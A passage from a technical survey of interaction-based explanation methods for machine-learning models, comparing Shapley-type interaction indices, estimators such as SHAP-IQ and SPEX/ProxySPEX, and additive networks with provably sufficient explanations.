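A variant, Faith-Banzhaf, gives all sets equal weight and drops the requirement to match the empty and full sets exactly. For the three-way AND, its surrogate is wrong by 1/8 on each of the eight inputs. *PolySHAP* (2026) extends the Faith-Shap regression to any chosen list of interactions, so an analyst could include a few triples without adding them all.

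### When the indices disagree about the sign

Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on a task for a team of up to 11 people. One person alone produces nothing. A larger team produces one unit per person, minus a penalty p for each pair of people, because any two may fail to cooperate. They argue that a good summary should give each person about 1 and each pair about −p. The table shows their results, plus an added column with the output predicted from the scores for a team of six, whose true output is 4.5 when p = 0.1.

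| Index | Person, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Person, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 | Predicted output of six people, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 | 4.4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 | 1.3 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 | 4.5 |

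At p = 0.1, two people help each other according to Shapley-Taylor, hinder each other according to Faith-Shap, and do not interact according to the Shapley interaction index. The prediction column is not a fair test of the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, because their scores are not meant to be added up.

The indices disagree because they weight contexts differently. With nobody else present, two people have an interaction of 2 − p, or 1.9, because neither can produce anything alone. The interaction is −1.1 with one other person present and −0.1 with two or more.

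| Index | Weight with nobody else | Weight with one other | Weight with two or more others | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 18.2% | 16.4% | 65.5% | 0.1 |
| Shapley interaction | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 4.5% | 8.2% | 87.3% | −0.091 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98.0% | −0.114 |

Tsai and colleagues also express these weights in continuous form. If every other feature is present with probability x, the pair's average interaction is a function of x. The Shapley interaction index averages this function over x from 0 to 1, weighting all values equally. Shapley-Taylor instead uses the weight 2(1 − x), which gives more weight to contexts near the baseline, where few other features are present. Faith-Shap uses 6x(1 − x), which gives more weight to contexts where about half are present. The Banzhaf interaction index is the function's value at x =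 ½.

The people who proposed Faith-Shap chose the team example, which suits their index. Its only irregularity is that one person alone produces nothing, which affects the contexts closest to empty, where Shapley-Taylor has its largest weights. Their second example has a similar irregularity: members of a family business work better together, except that the first one to join has unusually low costs. Here Faith-Shap gives each pair +0.07, the Shapley interaction index −0.12 and Shapley-Taylor −0.29.

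Shapley-Taylor's values are correct as measures of effects near the baseline. A person alone produces nothing, and two people starting from an empty team gain by working together. If the baseline is a meaningful starting point, such as a patient without any treatment, these effects may be what the user wants to know.

Dhamdhere and colleagues have their own counterexample to the Shapley interaction index, the majority rule, which outputs 1 when at least half of the features are present. The index gives every pair zero, and they argue that a rule about combinations should show some interaction between pairs. For an odd number of features, Faith-Shap also gives every pair zero. With three features, it represents the majority rule as an additive model in which each feature contributes 1/3.

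But Shapley-Taylor has a blind spot of its own. The table gives the score of each single feature, followed by that of each pair, for three rules on three features:

| The output is 1 when | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are present | 1/3, 1/2 | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 |
| At least two are present | 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 |
| At least one is present | 1/3, −1/2 | 1, −2/3 | 5/6, −1/2 |

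Shapley-Taylor gives "all three" and "at least two" identical scores. It also gives each pair a score of 1/3 for AND but −2/3 for OR, although an OR is an AND with presence and absence exchanged. For the other two indices, the pair scores for AND and OR are equal in size and opposite in sign.

The Shapley interaction index gives the same pair scores whatever the summary's maximum order, which is useful for comparing pair scores across studies with different maximum orders. If we extend the summary of the three-way AND to order three, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor assign the whole output to the triple, and their pair scores fall from 1/2 and 1/3 to 0. The Shapley interaction index still gives each pair 1/2. Tsai and colleagues consider this insensitivity to the maximum order a defect, because the scores then cannot divide up a fixed total.

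Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems true of these indices too, but the choice does not always matter. If a model has no interactions above order two, the three indices give every pair the same score, its Möbius coefficient. They differ only in how they account for larger interactions in a summary that stops at pairs. The surrogate's error is therefore worth reporting with the scores, since a large error suggests that the pair scores depend heavily on the choice of index.

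### The cost of computing the scores

Exact scores require the model's output on all 2ⁿ sets of features, so for longer inputs researchers usually estimate them from a sample of sets. The early estimators for the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor drew random orders of the features, which used many model runs for each update. Faith-Shap can use regression, in which every run helps to estimate every score. Tsai and colleagues counted the runs needed to bring the average squared error below 0.001:

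| Data | All sets | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 15 words | 32,768 | 887 | 2,781 | 3,960 |
| Bank marketing, 17 features | 131,072 | 894 | 7,368 | 10,422 |

Part of this advantage came from the estimator, not the index. SHAP-IQ, a method from Fumagalli and colleagues, reuses every model run for the other indices as well. It rewrites an index as one sum over all sets of features. Each output v(T) enters the score of S with a weight that depends only on the size of T and on how many members of S are in T. For a pair, outputs count positively when T contains both features or neither, and negatively when it contains exactly one. A single run can therefore update all the scores. The estimates are unbiased, and the chance of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where K is the number of sampled sets and σ² is the variance of one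 sample's contribution.

On 14-word film reviews, SHAP-IQ estimated the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor clearly more accurately than sampling feature orders did. For Faith-Shap, regression was more accurate on the reviews, but SHAP-IQ was more accurate on an artificial function with 30 features. SHAP-IQ can estimate Faith-Shap scores only for the largest sets, because the scores for smaller sets have no known simple form as sums of discrete derivatives.

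Exact scores remain useful for checking such estimates. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) speeds up the exact calculation of Faith-Shap, whose scores are Möbius coefficients plus a correction for larger sets. The correction that a set T contributes to the score of S depends only on how many features each contains. The algorithm can therefore go through the features one at a time and keep two running counts instead of comparing every pair of sets. It stores the rules for updating these counts in a tensor train, a way of writing a huge table as a chain of small ones.

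| Features | TT-FSI | Exact mode of the shapiq software library | Direct use of the Faith-Shap formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 ms | 2.5 ms | 21.7 ms |
| 14 | 25 ms | 2.0 s | 6.9 s |
| 16 | 156 ms | Out of memory | Over an hour |
| 20 | 7.95 s | Out of memory | Over an hour |

These times are for summaries up to order three, where the method's theoretical time bound is no better than the direct formula's. Kim and Lee attribute the speedup to constant factors. The memory saving is more fundamental, because the library built a table with a row and a column for every set of features. With 14 features, TT-FSI used 21 MB and the library 4.1 GB.

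TT-FSI needs all 2ⁿ outputs as its input, so it does not reduce the number of model runs. Kim and Lee put the limit at about 25 features, or 34 million sets. They averaged each output over 100 background samples, so their 20-feature example required about 105 million model evaluations before the eight-second calculation.

Longer inputs still require sampling, which becomes harder as the order of the interactions rises. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, show that with one common way of sampling sets, the variance of a SHAP-IQ-style estimate of Shapley interactions can grow in proportion to n for pairs and n² for triples. Their method handles more than 1,000 features by fitting a set of decision trees to the sampled outputs and computing the trees' interactions exactly.

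## Searching for a few large interactions in language models: AND-OR interactions and SPEX

A paragraph of text has too many sets of features to score them all. Two research groups argue that a trained network's output on any one input depends on only a few interactions, so a method can search for those and ignore the rest. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has tried to prove this and to show that the same interactions recur across inputs and models. A group based at the University of California, Berkeley, relies on this claim in its methods SPEX and ProxySPEX, which explain a model's outputs on inputs with hundreds of words.

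### AND and OR interactions

Zhang's group uses the Möbius coefficients from the first section and calls them AND interactions, because a set's coefficient counts towards the output only when all its members are present. The group adds OR interactions, which count when at least one member is present. The formula is similar, but it removes features instead of keeping them:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T), summed over all subsets T of S,

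where N is the full set of features and N∖T is what remains without T. For an OR of two words, the model outputs 0 with neither word and 1 otherwise. The pair's OR interaction is −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1, and each single word has 0. AND interactions need three terms for the same rule.

To use both kinds, the researchers split the model's output on every masked input into an AND part and an OR part, looking for the split that makes the total size of all interactions as small as possible. But every split, even a random one, reproduces the model's output on all 2ⁿ masked inputs exactly, so matching the output is not evidence that a split is right. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + (x₄ OR x₅), which can be written with three AND interactions and one OR interaction, or with six AND interactions.

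### When AND interactions are sparse

In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) prove that, under three conditions, a network has few large AND interactions. They measure outputs relative to the output with every feature hidden.

- No set of more than M features has an interaction.
- The average output never falls as the number of visible features rises.
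- Hiding features does not reduce the average output too quickly. With m′ features visible, it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m visible, for some constant p.

The proof limits the sum of all interactions of a given order. If that sum is small, only a few of the interactions can be large, unless positive and negative ones cancel. Let η be the sum of the order-k interactions divided by the sum of their absolute values. The number of order-k interactions above a threshold τ is at most on the order of n^(p+δ)/(τ|η|), where δ is a correction term. For n = 100 features and p = 1.5, n^p is 1,000, compared with about 75 million possible sets of five features. If the interactions cancel almost completely, η is close to zero and the bound is very weak.

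The researchers tested three language models on 1,000 sentences. They used ten words from each sentence as features, which gives 1,024 possible sets of words per sentence. They counted an interaction as large if it exceeded 5% of the largest one.

| Model | Sentences where the average output never falls | Large interactions in those sentences | Large interactions in the others | Theorem's upper bound |
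|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

The bounds allow 18 to 29% of all sets to have large interactions, so the measurements are stronger evidence of sparsity than the theorem. Sentences that broke the condition on the average output still had few large interactions, which suggests that sparsity does not require the condition. The estimated p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. The tests used M = 9, which excludes only the set of all ten words, so they give little evidence on whether longer texts have interactions among dozens of words.

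Ren and colleagues also describe functions with many AND interactions, such as an OR of many features or a function that depends on whether the number of visible features is odd or even. Random noise in the output also destroys sparsity. An AND interaction among s features adds and subtracts 2^s outputs, so if each output has independent noise, the interaction's noise has 2^s times the variance of a single output's noise, or 1,024 times for ten features.

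### Whether the interactions are "concepts"

Zhang's group has called these interactions symbolic concepts that the network encodes. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) call their group's claim "too counter-intuitive" to accept without more evidence, because the interactions might be only a mathematical rewriting of the output. They reason that learned concepts should recur across inputs of the same category and across networks trained for the same task, and should usually push the output in the same direction.

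The researchers tested this on networks for tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. Each input had about 20 to 80 large interactions, and a list of 30 to 100 interactions covered roughly 60 to 80% of the large ones in a category. The share of interactions that recurred between two networks rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 as the researchers restricted the comparison to stronger interactions. For randomly chosen sets, the share was usually below 0.05. An interaction typically had the same sign on more than 80% of the inputs where it was large, although this measure cannot fall below 50%.

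As one would expect, fewer interactions transferred across inputs when the researchers gave some training examples random labels, and the networks had few interactions between image patches when colour alone separated birds from backgrounds. The results therefore depend on what the network learned, not only on the formula. But the tests included no language models, for which such comparisons are harder because a word's position in a sentence, unlike a column in a table, doesn't mean the same thing from one input to the next.

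Chen and colleagues found a more serious problem with the combined AND-OR method. They ran the search for the smallest split twice on the same BERT language model, from different initial values, and kept the 100 largest interactions each time. The two lists shared only 21% of their interactions.

To fix this, they choose the splits for two models together. For each set of features, the main penalty applies only to the stronger of the two models' interactions, so a shared interaction is penalized only slightly more than one that appears in a single model. This increased the overlap in interactions between two sizes of BERT, between LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and between two image classifiers. Some increase was to be expected, because the penalty favors shared interactions. In all three comparisons, interactions among few features were more likely to be shared than interactions among many.

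Even with perfect transfer, two networks could compute an answer in different ways, like the two XOR networks in the first section, so "concept" seems too strong a word for what the tests establish. Li and Zhang themselves conclude that it is still hard to call the interactions an essential explanation of a network.

### Few terms in one basis, many in another

SPEX describes the value function in a different basis. A basis is a fixed set of simple functions that, with suitable weights, add up to any function. The basis functions for AND interactions equal 1 when all members of a set are present and 0 otherwise. Those of the Fourier basis equal +1 when an even number of members are present and −1 when an odd number are:

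v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all sets T,

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S), summed over all sets S,

where |S∩T| is the number of members of T that are present. The review model from the first section outputs 0 with neither word, −0.5 for "not", 2 for "good" and −1.5 for both. Its Fourier coefficients are 0 for the empty set, 1 for "not", −0.25 for "good" and −0.75 for the pair. The output for "not good" is then 0 − 1 + 0.25 − 0.75 = −1.5. The signs are easy to misread, because the positive coefficient for "not" means that the output is higher on average when "not" is absent.

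The Möbius coefficient of a set T is (−2)^|T| times the sum of F over all sets that contain T. For the pair, this gives 4 × (−0.75) = −3, the same interaction as before.

The number of terms a function needs depends on the basis. The table gives the number of non-zero terms for four functions of ten features. Parity is +1 when an even number of features are present and −1 otherwise.

| Function | AND interactions | OR interactions | Fourier coefficients |
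|---|---|---|---|
| All ten present (AND) | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| At least one present (OR) | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Parity | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Number of features present | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Keeping only the largest Fourier coefficients does not remove the difference between the bases. An AND of ten words has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, all of size 1/1,024, so any 200 of them would explain only about a fifth of the function's variance. The choice of basis matters less for short rules, since an AND of two words has four Fourier coefficients and an AND of five has 32. A claim that a model uses few interactions is therefore incomplete unless it names the basis.

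*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the Fourier basis because it handles noise better than the Möbius basis. An earlier algorithm that searched directly for Möbius coefficients failed in practice because that basis amplified noise. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all 2ⁿ outputs, so with ten features it has 1/1,024 of the noise variance of a single output. Converting Fourier estimates back to AND interactions reintroduces some of the amplification. For example, an error of 0.01 in the Fourier coefficient of a four-word set becomes an error of 0.16 in the AND interaction.

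### How SPEX finds large coefficients

An input with 100 features has about 79 million sets of up to five features. SPEX finds the important sets without checking each one. It chooses which features to mask so that it can work out the important sets from the model's outputs.

SPEX first connects each feature at random to some of eight switches. A feature is present when an odd number of its switches are on. The 256 settings of the switches produce 256 masked inputs, and SPEX runs the model on each. The Fourier transform of these outputs has 256 coefficients, each of which is the sum of a separate group, or bin, of the full function's 2ⁿ coefficients. If only a few of the 2ⁿ coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient.

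To identify that coefficient's set, SPEX repeats the 256 runs after reversing a fixed list of features, so that present features become absent and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if its set shares an odd number of features with the list. For example, the coefficient of {1, 3} changes sign for the list {1, 2} but not for the list {1, 3}. After several lists, the pattern of sign changes identifies the set.

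The lists come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communications, so SPEX can often recover the right set even if smaller coefficients in the same bin distort some of the signs. It then subtracts the recovered coefficient from the bins, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, and repeats the search. SPEX uses three random ways of connecting features to switches, because two coefficients that share a bin under one will probably be in different bins under another.

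Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about texts. On short inputs, it predicted the model's outputs about as well as the interaction indices from the previous section. On longer inputs, where computing those indices was impractical, it was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score single features. Its main drawback is that it needs many model runs, about 20,000 for 100 features.

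### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce this cost by first fitting a surrogate, which they call a proxy. The method has four steps:

1. Hide random subsets of the features, each feature with probability one half, and run the model on each masked input.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the model's output from the list of visible features.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest.
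4. If it reduces the error on held-out masks, re-estimate the kept coefficients by regression.

The third step uses a procedure from *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025). It works upwards from the ends of each tree. Where a tree splits on a feature, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients goes to the sets without that feature, and half their difference goes to the same sets with the feature added. Suppose a tree for the review model splits on "good" and then on "not". The branch without "good" has coefficients of −0.25 for the empty set and 0.25 for "not", and the branch with "good" has 0.25 and 1.75. The coefficient of the pair is half the difference between the two "not" coefficients, (0.25 − 1.75)/2 = −0.75.

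The tests used four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Model | Inputs | Features per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Classify film reviews | DistilBERT | 20 | 256–512 words |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions from several articles | Llama | 50 | 64–128 sentences |
| DROP | Count, sort and calculate from a paragraph | Llama | 50 | 256–512 words |
| MS-COCO | Match images with captions | CLIP | 50 | 60–85 image patches and words |

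For the two question-answering tasks, the value function measured how probable the model's original answer remained after masking. The main text and the appendix name different versions of Llama for these tasks, so the model's size is uncertain.

The researchers tested each surrogate on 1,000 new random masks per input. They measured faithfulness by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the variance of the model's output. They compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with LASSO, a regression that gives each feature one weight and sets many weights to zero. ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average. LASSO stopped improving as the number of model runs grew, which suggests that single-feature weights had reached their limit. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger numbers of runs.

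On the sentiment and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to reach the same R². Total computing time fell by less, by a factor of about three for sentiment and five for captioning. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.

### Why boosted trees work, and when they don't

Trees suit this problem because the important Fourier coefficients tend to be nested. Butler and colleagues measured this nesting with the direct subset rate. For each large coefficient, they removed one feature from its set at a time and counted how often the smaller set also had a large coefficient. The rate was consistently above 80% on samples from the sentiment and captioning tasks. They used SPEX for this measurement, so the trees did not cause the result. A stricter measure, which requires every smaller subset to have a large coefficient, fell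 somewhat as they included more coefficients.

The paper describes this as evidence that higher-order interactions come with their lower-order subsets. But that pattern also depends on the basis. An AND of three words has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for every subset, so its subset rate is 100%. Written as AND interactions, the same function has only a three-way term, so its rate is 0%. A high rate therefore does not show that the model responds to pairs of words separately, and someone who summarized it that way could report three pairwise rules for a model that has a single three-word rule.

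The method has trouble when a set of features has a large coefficient but its subsets do not. Boosted trees choose one split at a time, each time the one that most reduces the error. For the parity of five features, no single feature changes the average output, so there is no useful first split. The trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random sets of five features and no coefficients on their subsets. Butler and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the interactions may not represent the model's reasoning if the trees imitate the model badly.

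### Correcting the trees' errors

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. ProxySHAP, the tree-based method from the end of the previous section, which Thies and colleagues presented in May 2026, can correct for this when it estimates Shapley and Banzhaf interactions. Both indices are linear, so a set's score splits into two parts:

score for the model = score for the trees + score for the trees' errors.

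ProxySHAP calculates the trees' score exactly and uses SHAP-IQ's approach to estimate the remainder from the same masked inputs. It extracts the interactions much faster than ProxySPEX, whose Fourier calculation can take time proportional to 4^d for trees of depth d. ProxySHAP instead treats each leaf of a tree as a rule that requires some features to be present and others absent, and adds up the rules' contributions directly.

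Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 54 datasets, including tables, images, text and graphs. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression-based estimator, often by a factor of ten or more. Where possible, they measured errors against exact interactions, a more direct test than R², but enumerating every subset was feasible only up to 25 features. Many of the models explained on tables were themselves boosted trees, which favours ProxySHAP, but it kept its advantage on transformers and other networks.

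The correction is of little use for long inputs because its variance grows, as described in the previous section. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of model runs is much larger than n^(k−1) for interactions up to order k. In their tests on CLIP with about 60 to 72 features, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the explanations. For a long text, one would therefore usually use the trees alone. Two words that never appear on the same path through a tree then have an interaction of exactly zero, so some of the sparsity in the explanation comes from the trees.

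### Masked text and ordinary text

A high R² means an explanation predicts the model's output on randomly masked text. For a 300-word review, these masks leave about 150 words. Only about one in 3,000 leaves 180 or more, so a test with 1,000 masks will usually contain no text that is at least 60% complete. The masks replace hidden words with a marker for unknown words, so the test inputs look very different from the reviews people write.

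An explanation can therefore score well and still be wrong about the original text. Suppose the output is x₁ plus the AND of ten other words. With all words present, the output is 2, half of it from the AND. But only about one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten words, so the AND contributes 1/256 as much variance as x₁. A surrogate that leaves out the AND has an R² of 0.996, yet it predicts about 1 for the original text instead of 2. Random masking thus makes interactions among many words nearly undetectable, which may partly explain why SPEX and ProxySPEX find mostly small sets. Zhang's group avoids this problem by evaluating all 2ⁿ masks, but only for about ten words at a time.

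A second test in the ProxySPEX paper starts from the complete input, removes the features that the explanation identifies as most influential together, and measures how much the output changes. This is closer to ordinary use, because most of the text remains intact if the test removes only a few words. On all four datasets, removing the features ProxySPEX identified changed the output more than removing those LASSO identified. The test still does not check whether the individual interactions have the right size or sign.

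Replacing words instead of hiding them keeps the text natural. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" that favoured the wrong answer. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" had little effect, while replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to near zero. This is good evidence that the four words mattered together in this prompt, although it would be stronger if the researchers had also replaced other groups of four words.

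Sometimes the goal is to remove parts of a model. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to decide which attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, to remove from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each of three groups of three layers, with 96 heads per group, they switched off random subsets of heads 5,000 times and measured the model's accuracy on 120 American history questions. They then used the fitted surrogate to choose which heads to keep and tested the reduced model on the remaining 111 questions.

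ProxySPEX's selections gave higher accuracy than both LASSO's selections and the best of 5,000 random selections of the same size. Interactions accounted for more of the surrogate's variation in later layers, particularly interactions between heads in the same layer. Masking is not an artificial condition here, because people would use the masked model itself. But the test covers only one model and one school subject, and each test question changes accuracy by almost a percentage point.

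### Reading the results

Two hundred coefficients are far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible sets of words in a 300-word review, but still a long list for a person to read. Both SPEX papers list this as a limitation. Kang and colleagues add that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse, and that it may still need too many model runs for many uses.

Sanchez and Yu (2026) are similarly cautious about SPEX in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, although Yu is also an author of both SPEX papers. They rate methods on five levels of evidence. In their rating, SPEX partly meets three, including faithfulness to the model and agreement with outside knowledge, and leaves two unaddressed: whether different users would understand its results the same way, and whether its results lead to predictions that new experiments confirm.

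They also question one of SPEX's more intuitive results. In HotpotQA, people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX's top interactions contained more of these sentences than those of other indices. But the annotations only list the sentences, without information about how they combine. An explanation could match that list well and still be wrong about which sentences the model uses together.

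## Networks built with a fixed list of interactions

Researchers can choose the interactions first and build a network that cannot have any others, instead of searching a trained network for them. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, call networks self-interpretable if their structure provides the explanation. Fixing the interactions in advance guarantees that the list of them is complete, but the list can still be hard to turn into a short explanation of one prediction.

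### Neural additive models

The simplest list is an empty one. A neural additive model (NAM), introduced by Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gives each feature its own small neural network and adds up the outputs:

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each small network depends on one feature, so a single graph shows everything it does. In a classifier, the sum is a logit, so features can still interact in their effect on the probability.

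Agarwal and colleagues argue that these graphs describe exactly how the model computes a prediction, whereas a surrogate only approximates the model. The graphs also make the model easy to edit. In a model of reoffending trained on data from Florida, the graph for race assigned Black defendants a higher risk than white or Asian defendants. Setting that graph to zero removes its contribution. Agarwal and colleagues advise against leaving race out of the training data instead, because correlated features could then absorb its effect.

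The loss in accuracy depended on the dataset. NAMs performed about as well as ordinary networks at predicting deaths in intensive care (an AUC of 0.830 against 0.832) and card fraud (0.980 against 0.978). Their error was 5% higher on credit scores and 14% higher on California house prices.

### Adding pairs and larger sets

To allow interactions, the model gets one small network for each listed set of features T:

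F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T), summed over the sets in the list.

With 30 features there are already 435 possible pairs, so someone has to choose. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, let an ordinary network guide the choice. They train it, score sets of features with a version of Archipelago, and consider a larger set only if more than half of its subsets scored above a threshold. They then train a new additive network with only the chosen sets. The table gives its squared error on four datasets:

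| Largest set allowed | Appliance energy use | Bicycle rentals | House prices | Song year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.718 | 0.387 | 0.378 | 0.860 |
| Two | 0.763 | 0.127 | 0.302 | 0.842 |
| Three | 0.808 | 0.125 | 0.278 | 0.831 |
| Five | 0.801 | 0.149 | 0.272 | 0.821 |
| Ordinary network | 0.945 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.791 |

For bicycle rentals, most of the gain comes from the interaction between the hour and whether it is a working day. For appliances, all three models with interactions did worse than the one without, which Enouen and Liu attribute to a widening gap between training and test error. The ordinary network's poor result on bicycles probably reflects how it was trained, since *Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022) reports that an ordinary network explained 92.5% of the variance in bicycle rentals.

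The ordinary network did better only on song years and on a particle physics dataset. Enouen and Liu infer that these two contain important interactions among more than five features. That may be right, but their small networks also had far fewer units per layer than the ordinary one, and the selection step may have missed useful sets of five or fewer features.

Pairs also make the model harder to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that adding pairs to a boosted-tree additive model halved its error on bicycle rentals, from 99.8 to 49.4. But he argues that the learned surfaces are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know about the subject. His model restricts each pair to a single smooth hill or valley, and with 15 such surfaces its error was 66.0.

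Training can also discourage interactions without forbidding them. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) trains an ordinary network towards additivity and measures how much interaction remains. On average across six datasets, about 15% of the original network's interaction remained, according to the paper's squared measure.

### Sufficient explanations

Someone refused a loan may want to know which features determined the decision, but a full set of graphs does not show this directly. One precise answer is a sufficient explanation, which is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the same decision however the other features vary within a stated range. The full set of features is always sufficient, so the useful goal is to find the smallest sufficient set.

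Suppose an additive model approves applications that score at least 0, and one applicant scores 2.5. Within the stated range, three features could lower the score by at most 2, 1 and 1. If we let the last two vary freely, the score stays at 0.5 or above, so the first feature alone is a sufficient explanation. A greedy search that frees the first feature first has to keep the other two fixed, because freeing either could then lower the score to −0.5. It returns a two-feature explanation from which neither feature can be dropped, even though a one-feature explanation exists.

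The remedy for an additive model is to free features in order of the largest drop each can cause, starting with the smallest. This works because the worst cases of separate features add up. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) rank the features this way in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* using a verifier, a program that proves a statement about a network for every input in a region. The verifier narrows the range of possible values for each small network's largest drop until the features can be ranked. A simple search then needs one more query per feature, and a binary search needs fewer. Even in the worst case, the total number of queries grows only linearly with model size.

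Proving that an explanation is correct still matters for these networks, even though their graphs are exact. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced test points, the verifier confirmed only 31% of the resulting explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on another. The test points had missed narrow dips in the curves.

### Why interactions make the search hard

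When features interact, the harm from freeing one depends on which others are free, so no fixed ranking works. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies additive networks in which each listed set has at most k features. They state that, for some fixed k, deciding whether a sufficient explanation of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The same problem is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard for networks with unrestricted interactions.

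The better-known class NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a timetable without clashes. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is the set of features to fix, and the responses are all the ways of varying the rest. Even checking one proposed set can be hard, since it means confirming that no response changes the decision. A Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in Σ₂ᵖ. Under standard assumptions, the number of verifier queries needed to solve it in the worst case grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the model.

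The published proof has a gap. It starts from logical formulas made of conditions with at most d variables each, but it also requires one condition to contain every variable. Such a formula has at most d variables in total, so a computer can solve it by trying every case.

The theorem still holds, and a direct construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a list of conditions about two groups of switches, with at most three switches per condition. Deciding whether some setting of the first group makes at least one condition true, whatever the second group does, is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem. Now build an additive network with one feature for each switch in the second group and two features, "on" and "off", for each switch in the first. In the input to be explained, all the "on" and "off" features equal 1. The score starts at −½ and changes as follows:

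- For each switch in the first group, it falls by a large amount if "on" and "off" are both 0, and rises by 1 if both are 1.
- For each condition that holds, it rises by 1.

A sufficient explanation must fix "on" or "off" for every switch in the first group, because otherwise both could drop to 0. If the size limit equals the number of those switches, the explanation fixes exactly one of the two for each switch and nothing else, which amounts to choosing a setting. The explanation is sufficient exactly when that setting beats every response. Each component has at most three features, and a standard trick with extra features reduces the components to pairs.

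Every interaction in this network is listed correctly and is simple enough to write in one line, but it is hard to work out what the components guarantee together.

### A stricter condition that is easier to check

Refaeli and colleagues make the search manageable by requiring a stronger form of sufficiency. A set of features is strongly sufficient if the decision stays the same even when each component receives its own values for the free features, including those it shares with other components.

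Their example has two components, f₁₂ and f₂₃, and three features that each take the value 0 or 1. The input is (1, 0, 1), and the proposed explanation fixes the first and third features and leaves the second, x₂, free.

| Value of x₂ | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both components | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in both components | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 in f₁₂, 1 in f₂₃ | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Each real input has only one value of x₂, so the score is always 1 and the set is sufficient. But it is not strongly sufficient, because the last row gives a negative score. Strong sufficiency does not account for the way the two effects of x₂ cancel.

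The result also depends on how the function is split into components. Subtracting 5x₂ from f₁₂ and adding it to f₂₃ changes no prediction. The components then equal −2 and 3 whatever x₂ is, and the same set becomes strongly sufficient. Purification removes this freedom, but the definition of strong sufficiency does not require purification.

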